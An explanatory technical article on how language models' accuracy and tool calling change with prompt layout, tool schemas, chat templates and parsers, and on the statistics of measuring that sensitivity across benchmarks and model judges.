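# Robustness of language models to changes in prompt structure, tool order and output format

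## How a request becomes the text a model reads and the output a program parses

A large language model is a program that continues text, so a request to it has to be written as text. The same request can nearly always be laid out in more than one way. Its headings can be followed by colons or dashes, its items can come in a different order, and it can ask for a reply in plain prose or in JSON (a common notation for data, built from names and values inside braces). Layouts of one request that all have the same information and the same correct answer are called its format variants. Robustness to format is the extent to which a model keeps giving correct answers when only the layout changes. To measure it, researchers score a model on several variants and report the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest, or the flip rate, which is the share of test items that the model gets right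 under one variant and wrong under another.

Layout also matters when a model uses tools, because a program has to read the model's output. A tool is a function, such as a temperature lookup or a database query, that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls for it. A formatting error that no person would notice can keep the tool from running.

### One question and two tools

In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to Transformers, a library for running open models, a user asks for the current temperature in Paris. A developer has supplied two Python functions, one for the temperature at a location and one for the wind speed. At this stage the request consists of two lists. The first contains the developer's standing instruction (answer weather queries in the unit used locally) and the user's question, which are both messages. The second contains the tool definitions,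 each of which gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments. The full set of definitions given to a model is its tool schema.

The library can write the definitions itself. It takes the function's name, the names and types of its arguments and the explanatory comment at the top, and ignores the code inside. So the model never sees the function, only a description of it, and that description can take many shapes. Here is the temperature tool in JSON:

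```json
{
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "description": "Get the current temperature at a location.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City, Country"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The same tool in XML, which marks structure with paired tags:

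```xml
<tool>
  <name>get_current_temperature</name>
  <description>Get the current temperature at a location.</description>
  <parameters>
    <location type="string" required="true">City, Country</location>
    <unit type="string" required="true" choices="celsius, fahrenheit"/>
  </parameters>
</tool>
```

And in YAML, which does it with indentation:

```yaml
name: get_current_temperature
description: Get the current temperature at a location.
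parameters:
  type: object
  properties:
    location:
      type: string
      description: City, Country
    unit:
      type: string
      enum: [celsius, fahrenheit]
  required: [location, unit]
```

A reader who knows the three notations learns the same facts from each, but their rules differ. Extra spaces at the start of a line have no effect in JSON but can move an item to another level in YAML. Conventions also vary among developers who use JSON. According to Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, most frameworks wrap each definition in an outer object that labels it as a function, while some take only the inner object.

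### From lists to tokens

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the numbered pieces of text that make up its vocabulary. In Qwen's *Key Concepts*, for example, the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". The chat template is the fixed pattern that turns the list of messages and tools into the string that these tokens encode. Most of the tokens stand for ordinary text, but a few are special tokens, reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the start of a turn or of a tool call.

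Qwen3's template puts the tool definitions at the top, in a system turn. A special token opens the turn, followed by the JSON definitions inside a pair of tags, then an instruction on how to write a tool call. The user's question follows in its own turn. The string ends just after the opening of an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without that opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

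OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models receive a quite different string for the same request. Their tool definitions go into a "developer" message, in a notation that resembles the programming language TypeScript. The choice of unit is written as `"celsius" | "fahrenheit"`, and each description becomes a comment on the line above its argument. Token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. OpenAI's formatting rules even require an empty line after every function definition, and the company advises developers to follow the rules closely if they want accurate calls.

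Even models trained from the same base model can use different chat templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both started from the same Mistral base model, but Mistral's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a role marker at the start of every turn. Developers can also change the input by accident. If they render the template to text and then tokenize it separately, the tokenizer may duplicate the start-of-text token that the template already added, which Hugging Face says can hurt performance.

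### The call, the parser and the answer

The model continues the Paris string with a tool call, the text that a model writes to have a tool run with given arguments. In Qwen3 a special token opens the call. With the model's reasoning mode off, as Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, point out, this token comes first in the output exactly when the model calls a tool rather than replying in words. What follows it is, in Qwen3's case, a JSON object:

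```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

Qwen 3.5 has moved to an XML style, which vllm-mlx's *qwen3 xml tool parser* documents:

```text
<function=get_current_temperature>
<parameter=location>Paris, France</parameter>
<parameter=unit>celsius</parameter>
</function>
```

(It is XML in style only; a strict XML reader would reject the equals signs in the tag names.) A YAML version would look like this:

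```yaml
name: get_current_temperature
arguments:
  location: Paris, France
  unit: celsius
```

Real models produce the first two layouts. The YAML version is a transcription for comparison, and vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual of a widely used program for running models, lists no parser for it. The manual lists models that write their calls as lines of Python, and NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* adds GLM-4.7, which puts the name and value of each argument in separate tags, and Gemma 4, which uses its own non-JSON grammar. Some of this variety has a practical reason. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains that JSON requires heavy escaping when an argument contains many lines of code, because every line break and quotation mark inside the string needs special notation, and that the team designed an XML-style format to avoid this. A short argument such as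 "Paris, France" contains no line breaks or quotation marks, so it needs no escaping.

Code called a parser then finds the tool call in the model's output and extracts the tool's name and arguments. Each parser looks for a particular pattern of characters, so vLLM has separate parsers for many model families. In the gpt-oss example in Hugging Face's *Response Parsing*, the output begins with the model's reasoning about a weather question, followed by a header with the tool's name and then the arguments in JSON. The parser uses search patterns to sort these into a message with separate fields.

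A tool call that does not match the parser's pattern is lost, even if its content is sensible. When a call is malformed, TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models, treats the whole output as plain text and extracts no tool call. vLLM also warns that arguments can be malformed when it extracts calls from text generated without constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break a required grammar.

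If the parser succeeds, the program runs the temperature function and gets 22. It adds the call and the result to the list of messages, the template renders the longer list, and the model writes its final answer, that the temperature in Paris is 22°C. Templates also differ in how they format the result. Qwen3's template presents it as a special kind of user message, while gpt-oss's puts it in a separate message under the tool's name.

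The scaffold is the program that supplies the prompt and the tools and parses the output. (Gong and colleagues use the word to mean the fixed part of the prompt.) A developer can use the same model in many scaffolds, and coding assistants such as Cline and OpenCode each have their own conventions for tool calls.

### Where the layout can change

The Paris request offers at least six places where someone can alter the layout and leave the meaning alone.

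| What changes | One layout | Another layout | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separators and casing | "Tools:" as a heading | "TOOLS -" as a heading | The author of the prompt |
| Field order | The tool's name, then its description | The description, then the name | The library or the developer |
| Tool order | Temperature first | Wind speed first | The scaffold |
| Special tokens | One marker for every turn, followed by the role as a word | A different marker for each role | The chat template |
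| Tool-call syntax | A JSON object with name and arguments | The name in a header, the arguments below it | The template and the parser |
| Answer format | "It is 22°C in Paris." | `{"temperature": 22, "unit": "celsius"}` | The author of the prompt |

The last column matters to anyone testing a model. An author can rewrite a heading in seconds, but whoever changes the tool-call syntax must change both the template's instructions and the parser, or the test will measure a mismatch between them. Field order can vary in tool calls as well as in definitions. The model in Hugging Face's guide writes the arguments before the name, whereas Qwen3 writes the name first, and a parser that reads the call as a JSON object will accept either order.

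### When two layouts count as equivalent

Two layouts are equivalent if they give the model the same information, permit the same actions and have the same correct answer. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test for tools, in which the tool schema changes while the tasks, the actions a program can execute and the states those actions can reach stay fixed.

Equivalent schemas can differ in more than punctuation. A developer could merge the two weather tools into one, with an extra argument that selects temperature or wind speed. The merged schema allows exactly the same lookups as the original, so the two are equivalent, but the correct call is now a different string. "The same correct answer" therefore has to mean the same executed action and the same final reply. A scorer that compares the text of calls would mark some correct calls as failures.

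Other changes that look harmless alter the task. For example, removing `unit` from the list of required arguments and giving it a default of Celsius changes which calls are valid. Published examples contain both kinds of definition: Qwen's weather function requires only the location, while vLLM's requires the location and the unit. Qwen's guide has one sample call for San Francisco with the unit and another without it. Both are valid there, but under vLLM's definition the call without the unit would be an error. The result can differ too, since a call that omits the unit returns Celsius, whereas vLLM's own sample call for San Francisco specifies Fahrenheit. If a model did better with one of these definitions than with the other, that would be weak evidence of sensitivity to layout, because the two tasks are different.

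Letter case also needs care. "Tools" and "TOOLS" are interchangeable as headings, but `Celsius` is not an allowed value where the definition lists `celsius`. Programs can also expect different types for the same value. OpenAI's API represents a call's arguments as a string that contains JSON, while Hugging Face's Transformers library expects the object itself. The two look almost identical to a person, but Hugging Face warns that passing the string may cause errors or strange behaviour. Qwen also specifies an object.

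Two layouts can be equivalent in this sense even if a given model handles only one of them well. Zephyr's turn markers convey the same information to a person as Mistral's, but Hugging Face expects either model to perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI says that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside its own format, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies that host the models to expect at least worse function calling if they convert requests incorrectly. The maker has therefore warned developers about poor scores under a foreign template. Poor scores after swapping the two weather tools are harder to excuse, because no manual specifies which tool to put first.

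### Why a model can react to layout at all

A model of this kind calculates, for every position, how probable each possible next token is given all the tokens before it. If x is the rendered request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the output, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The layout reaches the model along with the content, because no earlier stage strips it out. Two format variants are therefore different values of x, and under the formula they can give the correct answer different probabilities. The output's layout also becomes part of the context, because the model conditions each new token on the ones it has already written. For example, a model that writes the arguments first has to generate "Paris, France" before it names a tool.

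How close the probabilities for two variants are depends on what the model learned in training, and training text contains some layouts far more often than others. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of general text. The base model does not yet know the chat template, as Qwen notes of its own base models. It learns the template and the syntax for tool calls in later training, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that many developers have used a single tool template for that training.

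Most of this later training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, render them with a chat template and adjust the model to make the example replies more probable. This trains the model on whatever layouts the examples use.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend partly on format. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team checked the format of every tool call and penalised the tokens of invalid calls.

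## Building the variants and scoring a model across them

The prompt's format is part of the model's input, so each benchmark score applies to one model under one format. To measure the format's effect, an evaluator has to write rules that generate plausible formats, sample from them, and run the same items under each sampled format. The evaluator then reports the mean score, worst score, spread and flip rate. A mistake at any of these steps tends to make the model look fragile, because the scores change with the format. Much of the work is therefore ruling out mistakes.

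### Writing a grammar of formats

If an evaluator picks a few variants by hand, the result depends on the evaluator's taste. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead wrote a grammar, a short set of rules that generates every format they were willing to call equivalent. Their tool, FormatSpread, combines this grammar with a search procedure.

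The grammar's basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the data. One function sets the descriptor's casing (as written, title case, upper case or lower case), and a string joins each field to the next. Another rule handles lists of options, whose labels can be digits, letters or Roman numerals, with or without brackets.

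```text
field   = casing(descriptor) + separator + data
prompt  = field + joiner + field + joiner + ...
option  = a field whose descriptor is casing(word) + gap + label
```

Three formats of one task might look like this:

```text
Format 1    Passage: {text} || Answer: {answer}

Format 2    PASSAGE - {text}
            ANSWER - {answer}

Format 3    passage::{text}
            answer::{answer}
```

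Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules produce both and their descriptors are the same words, so the grammar never replaces "Passage" with "Text". This is stricter than necessary, but it avoids any dispute over whether two variants mean the same thing.

A few side conditions keep the variants natural. If two fields share a line, their separators cannot contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format must change together. When the option labels change from A and B to I and II, an instruction to answer "A or B" must change too. A grammar for tool definitions would work the same way. Its fields would be the tool's name, description and arguments, its choices would include the notation and the order of the tools, and a side condition would pair each tool-call syntax with its own parser.

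A quicker way to get variants is to have a language model write them, which also varies the wording. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write an average of more than 200 paraphrases of each task's instruction, then checked them all by hand. About one in ten paraphrases was wrong for LMENTRY, a set of simple word tasks, and about one in six for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They concluded that checking by hand is unnecessary. That is reasonable for a mean over 200 instructions, because a few bad ones hardly change it. But the check is still needed when reporting the worst score or the spread, because an instruction that misstates the task is likely to score lowest, and the minimum then reflects that mistake.

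One faulty template can distort a study's results. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that the first version of their benchmark contained a template that reversed the meaning of the permitted answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every model they tested. They withdrew that version because of this and other defects.

### Searching for the extremes on a budget

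Running every format on every item takes a lot of compute. A task with 2,500 items and 320 formats needs 800,000 runs. A modest random sample of formats is enough to estimate the mean, but the spread depends on the highest- and lowest-scoring formats, which a small sample will usually miss. Sclar and colleagues estimated that increasing the sample from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested, and a spread over 5 formats isn't comparable with one over 320.

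FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and its accuracy is the payout. For each format, the program keeps a Beta distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy from 0 to 1 is. The distribution starts centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 70%, the starting distribution is Beta(11.7, 5), which carries about as much weight as 17 observed answers.

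In each round the program draws one random value from every format's distribution and picks the format with the highest draw. It runs that format on a small batch of items that the format has not yet had (20 in the paper's comparison of search methods) and updates the distribution:

accuracy of format i ~ Beta(αᵢ + right answers so far, βᵢ + wrong answers so far)

For the first half of the budget, the program picks the format with the highest draw each time. It soon stops picking formats with poor results, so the remaining runs go to the stronger ones. For the second half, it picks the format with the lowest draw, starting from the counts it already has. This method, called Thompson sampling, needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models behind an API.

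With a budget of 51,200 runs and 320 formats, it came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points, and upper-confidence-bound sampling, a common alternative, came within 11. For the task with 2,500 items, 5% of the 800,000 possible runs were enough to come within 2 points.

Sclar and colleagues had good evidence that a simpler search, which starts from one format and keeps any small change that helps, would fail. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked how often accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. This happened in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, while a random order would give 33.3%. A format's score is therefore almost no help in choosing which small change to make next.

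### The results of 2023

Sclar and colleagues applied the method to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples in the same format as the question. The researchers used the same examples in the same order for every format, so only the format varied.

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. With the search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B, run at reduced numerical precision, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. Those two medians are not directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by a different method. OpenAI's API did not supply the probabilities they used to score LLaMA.

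How well a format worked depended on the model. The better of two formats on one model was also better on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Comparing models under a single shared format is therefore a problem, because the choice of format can decide which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

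The method does not depend on these numbers, which come from 2022 and 2023 models and don't show how large the effect is in today's far stronger models.

### Which numbers to report

Mizrahi and colleagues argued generally against scoring a model under a single instruction, using 6.5 million instances from 20 models and 39 tasks. Most of their variants change the wording, so their results apply to layout only by analogy. They compared model rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen BIG-bench Hard tasks. T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one instruction and ninth under another.

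Each instruction's score comes from only 100 items and so has a standard error of up to 5 points, which means some of this reshuffling among models of similar strength must be noise. Not all of it is, because the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

They also argue that different users need different summaries of the scores. A developer releasing a model to the public can't know how people will lay out their requests, and so should look at the average over many variants. A company building one product on the model can tune its prompt, so it should compare models by their best variant. The choice of summary can change how models rank. On LMENTRY, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but fell behind on average because they did badly on many of the paraphrases. However, the best of 200 scores on 100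 items each will overstate a model's performance, so anyone who uses that figure should run the winning variant again on new items.

For robustness, the worst score matters more than the best because it approximates what an unlucky developer would get. The spread between the two is how much that developer could gain by changing the format. Neither number measures changes on individual items. If a new format makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same, and only the flip rate includes those twenty changes.

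### A worked example

Suppose that an evaluator runs one model on 200 items in five formats.

| Format | Items right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 142 | 71% |
| B | 148 | 74% |
| C | 136 | 68% |
| D | 146 | 73% |
| E | 140 | 70% |

The mean is 71.2%, the worst score is 68% and the spread is 6 points. These results are not enough to conclude that format B is better than format C.

A score of 71.2% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.712 × 0.288 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 2.33 standard deviations on average. So if the five formats were equally good and the evaluator had tested each on its own random set of 200 items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would still average 2.33 × 3.2, or about 7.5 points, which is more than the observed 6.

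But the formats shared their items. An item that is hard under one format is usually hard under the others, so much of the sampling error is common to all five scores and cancels when the evaluator compares them. To take advantage of this, the evaluator has to pair the results item by item, here for the best and the worst format:

| | Right under C | Wrong under C |
|---|---|---|
| Right under B | 126 | 22 |
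| Wrong under B | 10 | 42 |

The 126 items that the model got right both times and the 42 it got wrong both times carry no information about which format is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 32. If neither format had an advantage, they should split about 16 to 16, and the test measures how far the actual split is from that:

χ² = (22 − 10)² / (22 + 10) = 144 / 32 = 4.5

This gives a p-value of 0.034, or 0.050 with the exact version of the test, which is better for small counts. Taken at face value, the result is borderline significant.

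The p-value for B against C is misleadingly low, because the evaluator chose that pair after seeing that they had the highest and lowest scores. Five formats make ten pairs, and the pair with the largest gap will often look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of pairs and gives 0.34, which is somewhat too severe because the pairs overlap. A test based on the range of the five scores gives about 0.21, if every pair of formats disagrees on roughly as many items as B and C do. Either way, the data provide no good evidence that B would beat C on new items. Even when all the formats are tested on the same items, five equally good formats would produce a spread of about 4.7 points by chance.

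A cleaner design uses one set of items to pick the best and worst formats and a second set to compare them, which makes the Bonferroni correction unnecessary. At this rate of disagreement, about 350 new items would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. Testing all ten pairs on a single set with the correction would require about 600 items, which is more than many benchmarks have.

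The flip rate for this pair is (22 + 10) / 200, or 16%. Over all five formats it is at least that high, since other items may flip between other pairs. A 16% flip rate is consistent with a spread that may be due to chance. The format has no proven effect on how many items the model gets right, but on about one item in six the model was right under one format and wrong under the other, which matters to a user who asks one question at a time.

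Some of those flips may have nothing to do with format, because a model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The evaluator should therefore also run one format twice and measure how many items flip between the identical runs. If 9% do, the format accounts for only about 7 of the 16 points. The evaluator needs this baseline even with random sampling turned off. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) notes that the inference program vLLM can produce slightly different results depending on which other requests are in the same batch, even when it always takes the most probable token.

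### When the scorer makes the error

Scorers sometimes misjudge which answers are correct, a possibility the example has left out so far. Their mistakes often depend on the format, because changing the layout of the prompt tends to change the layout of the reply.

Most of FormatSpread's results come from probability ranking, in which the scorer takes the permitted answer that the model assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact prefix matching, in which the model writes freely and the scorer checks whether the output begins with the right answer. Under prefix matching, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Under some formats, the models often wrote something other than a permitted answer. For the Falcon models, accuracy under a format correlated closely with the share of recognisable answers (0.93 to 0.96).

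The scoring method can determine which prompt format gets the higher accuracy. On a task that asks for the type of stereotype in a passage, probability ranking gave 4.3% accuracy with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. Prefix matching gave 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes more from the scoring methods than from the models. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that vary the wording, the option labels and the way of asking for the answer. They scored the results first with each benchmark's usual automatic method, which was probability ranking for multiple-choice questions and answer extraction and matching for most of the others. They then scored them with a judge, a language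 model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

With probability ranking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation; 1.7 would fit. The models' rankings also varied less across templates with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

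| Benchmark | Customary scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first row is the paper's headline result (0.31 against 0.92 in its introduction) and covers only four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the much harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the same four models still changed often when the judge scored them.

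On the multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to a judge also changed the model's task, since it now had to write an answer instead of only supplying probabilities for the options. Either change could explain the improvement. On MATH, the customary method, which simplifies each expression and tests whether two expressions are algebraically equal, was as steady as the judge. The scorer therefore needs to recognise a correct answer in any reasonable form, which a carefully written program can do.

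Hua and colleagues also had people mark, for each benchmark, one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template, which they present as further evidence of stability. On the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%. An automatic scorer cannot have caused these differences, because people marked the answers. The data support the claim that average scores are steadier than earlier studies suggested, but not the stronger claim that templates have little effect on whether an answer is correct. As in the worked example, the changes largely cancel out in the average.

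### Whether the judge is steady

A judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so it may be sensitive to that prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed JudgeSense partly as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*. JudgeSense has 880 items from existing collections with human labels, and covers four kinds of judgement: whether a statement is true, how coherent a summary is on a scale of one to five, which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and which of two replies is better. Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same thing in different words. For example, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate".

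Each judge sees both instructions and also sees an unchanged instruction a second time. The main measure is the difference between two rates of agreement:

cost of rewording = agreement across the two wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording

Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on truth, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance across the 25 judges, excluding results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Much of the drop for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which leaves room for small shifts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Several judges came from the same companies and probably share weaknesses. When the researchers allowed for that, only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded 2 points, the threshold for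 a practically important effect that they had set after seeing the first judge's results. Nobody independent of them has confirmed that all forty pairs of instructions are equivalent.

Individual results show why it is useful to repeat the same instruction. On coherence, the judge listed as llama3-8b gave the same verdict every time the instruction was repeated, but only 66.8% of the time across wordings, a drop of 33 points. The judge deepseek-v4-flash gave the same verdict on 67.0% of items when the instruction was repeated and 61.6% across wordings, a drop of only 5 points. This smaller drop doesn't show that the second judge is more robust to wording, because its verdicts vary so much under the same wording that there is little agreement left to lose. Similarly, when an evaluator subtracts a high repeat baseline from a flip rate, a small remainder is not evidence of stability.

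In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it measures variation across repeated trials, not the effect of changing the format. The order of the two replies varied at random between trials, so part of the 13.6% may be sensitivity to order. A second, equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, but that figure comes from only ten questions. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary use.

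This undermines *Flaw or Artifact?* less than it first appears to. The judge in that study compares each response with a correct answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and none of JudgeSense's tasks provides such an answer. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging prompt throughout each benchmark, so a quirk in its wording would shift the scores of all 12 templates together and would not, by itself, create or hide a spread between them. Their human markers largely agreed with the judge, and replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

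They did not test changes to the judge's own instructions, and JudgeSense gives reason for concern about those. Two laboratories that score the same outputs with differently worded judges may well get different accuracies. An evaluator should therefore check answers with a program wherever possible, as it is for most tool calls. Where a judge is necessary, it is sensible to keep its prompt fixed across all variants, publish that prompt, and run a sample of verdicts twice. Those repeats should go through the same software as the real evaluation. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

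### When the renderer makes the error

The remaining source of false alarms is the code that writes the variants. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, describes a case that could easily have been mistaken for format sensitivity.

During training, the team presented tool definitions in several notations, using code that converted the original JSON into more compact forms. Early versions of that code sometimes left out an argument's details if it could take more than one type or if those details were in a shared definition elsewhere in the file. For example, one airline-reservation tool had a `passenger` argument whose fields were in a shared definition. The tool required a field named `dob`, but the compact text omitted it, and the model sometimes supplied `date_of_birth` instead. The call then failed, and the model had to try again.

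When the team restored the missing information, accuracy on the single-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, rose from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of definition format and call syntax. This is only a rough estimate of the effect, because it comes from a single evaluation run with no breakdown by format. But 2.3 points is about as large as many differences between formats that researchers treat as findings. Before the repair, the compact and JSON definitions did not contain the same information, so an evaluator who compared them could have wrongly concluded that the model was worse at reading compact notation. The K2 Team warns that in such code "mistakes could surface as apparent model failures".

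A second program can check each variant for missing information by rebuilding the structure from the rendered definition and comparing it with the original field by field. If that program cannot recover `dob` from the compact text, a model cannot be expected to recover it either.

Errors in the chat template can be as damaging. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which compares two ways of giving a model facts, found that leaving out the template lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on Qwen3-8B and by 5.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama model, rendering the system and user parts in separate calls duplicated the start-of-text token and added an empty system header, which lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. The paper recommends checking that two token sequences are identical wherever they are supposed to be. For a study of formats, this means checking that each variant's tokens differ from the original's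 only where intended.

Some evaluation programs also paste the whole conversation history into one user message instead of having the template render each message separately. The information is the same either way, but *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that three Qwen models scored about 6 to 8% higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL when the template rendered the messages. Two research groups that format the history differently could mistake this effect of layout for a difference between their models.

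Faults in the parser are easier to isolate, because an evaluator can save the model's outputs and parse them again without running the model. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* did this on single-turn BFCL cases and recovered correct calls. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, had written its calls in a fenced block of JSON instead of the particular pair of tags the parser required. This method works only for single calls. In a longer task, the model would have seen the recovered call's result and might have written something different afterwards, so the evaluator has to correct the parser and run the whole task again.

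## Changing the prompt's layout and its special tokens

A prompt's writer chooses its headings, separators and notation, and the chat template then adds special tokens that the writer seldom sees. Changing the notation has hurt later models less than earlier ones, at least on a set of Python problems that two research groups have used. An error in the template can still stop a strong model from calling its tools.

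### One prompt in four notations

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, formatted the same prompts as plain text, Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists), YAML and JSON, without changing their content. Each prompt had five parts: a persona for the model, the task instructions, examples, instructions about the output, and the user's request. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and two of GPT-4, all from 2023.

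The table gives the spread over the four notations, in points. It leaves out one version of GPT-3.5-turbo, whose results were close to the other's.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 19.6 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| NER Finance (finding names in financial text) | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
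| CodeXGLUE, Java to C# | 11.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| CodeXGLUE, C# to Java | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval-X (translating code) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| FIND (working out what a function does) | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

The abstract reports that GPT-3.5-turbo's performance varied by up to 40% on a code translation task. The paper's main table shows a smaller effect. The model's largest spread on translation in that table is 11.9 points, from 66.5 with plain text to 78.4 with JSON, a relative gain of 18%.

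The abstract also describes GPT-4 as more robust. The newer GPT-4 model did have a narrower spread on average (6.9 points, against 11.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo), but its spread was wider than GPT-3.5-turbo's on two of the three translation benchmarks. The older GPT-4-32k had the widest spread, on HumanEval, where it solved 76.2% of the problems with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. GPT-3.5-turbo got its best HumanEval score with JSON, so a fault in the JSON prompts is unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-4-32k may have written its replies in a form that the scorer could not run, in which case the drop has little to do with its ability to code.

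He et al. picked the best and worst notations after seeing the scores, so their p-values need a Bonferroni correction. The correction factor is 12 because their test was one-sided and four notations form 12 ordered pairs. Most of the p-values were below 0.001 and remain significant after the correction. The two that don't are both for GPT-4-1106-preview, on HumanEval and FIND.

No notation was best for every model. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest with JSON, while both GPT-4 models scored lowest with it. Plain text came last for all four models on all three translation benchmarks, which is the only consistent pattern in the table.

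The paper reports that, with sampling turned off, only 16% of GPT-3.5-turbo's MMLU responses were identical between Markdown and JSON prompts. This measure probably compared the wording of the replies as well as the chosen option, because the model must have chosen the same option more than 16% of the time. It got about 50% of the questions right with Markdown and 60% with JSON, and two unrelated sets of answers with those accuracies would both be right on about 30% of questions.

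### Later tests of notation

In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) ran GPT-4o ten times on each of HumanEval's 164 problems with each prompt layout in July 2025. The average pass rate was 90.1% with JSON, 89.0% with Markdown, 88.6% with the original prompts and 87.3% with YAML. The 2.8-point spread could be due to chance with so few problems. The share of problems that the model solved in all ten runs varied more, from 73.2% with YAML to 79.9% with JSON.

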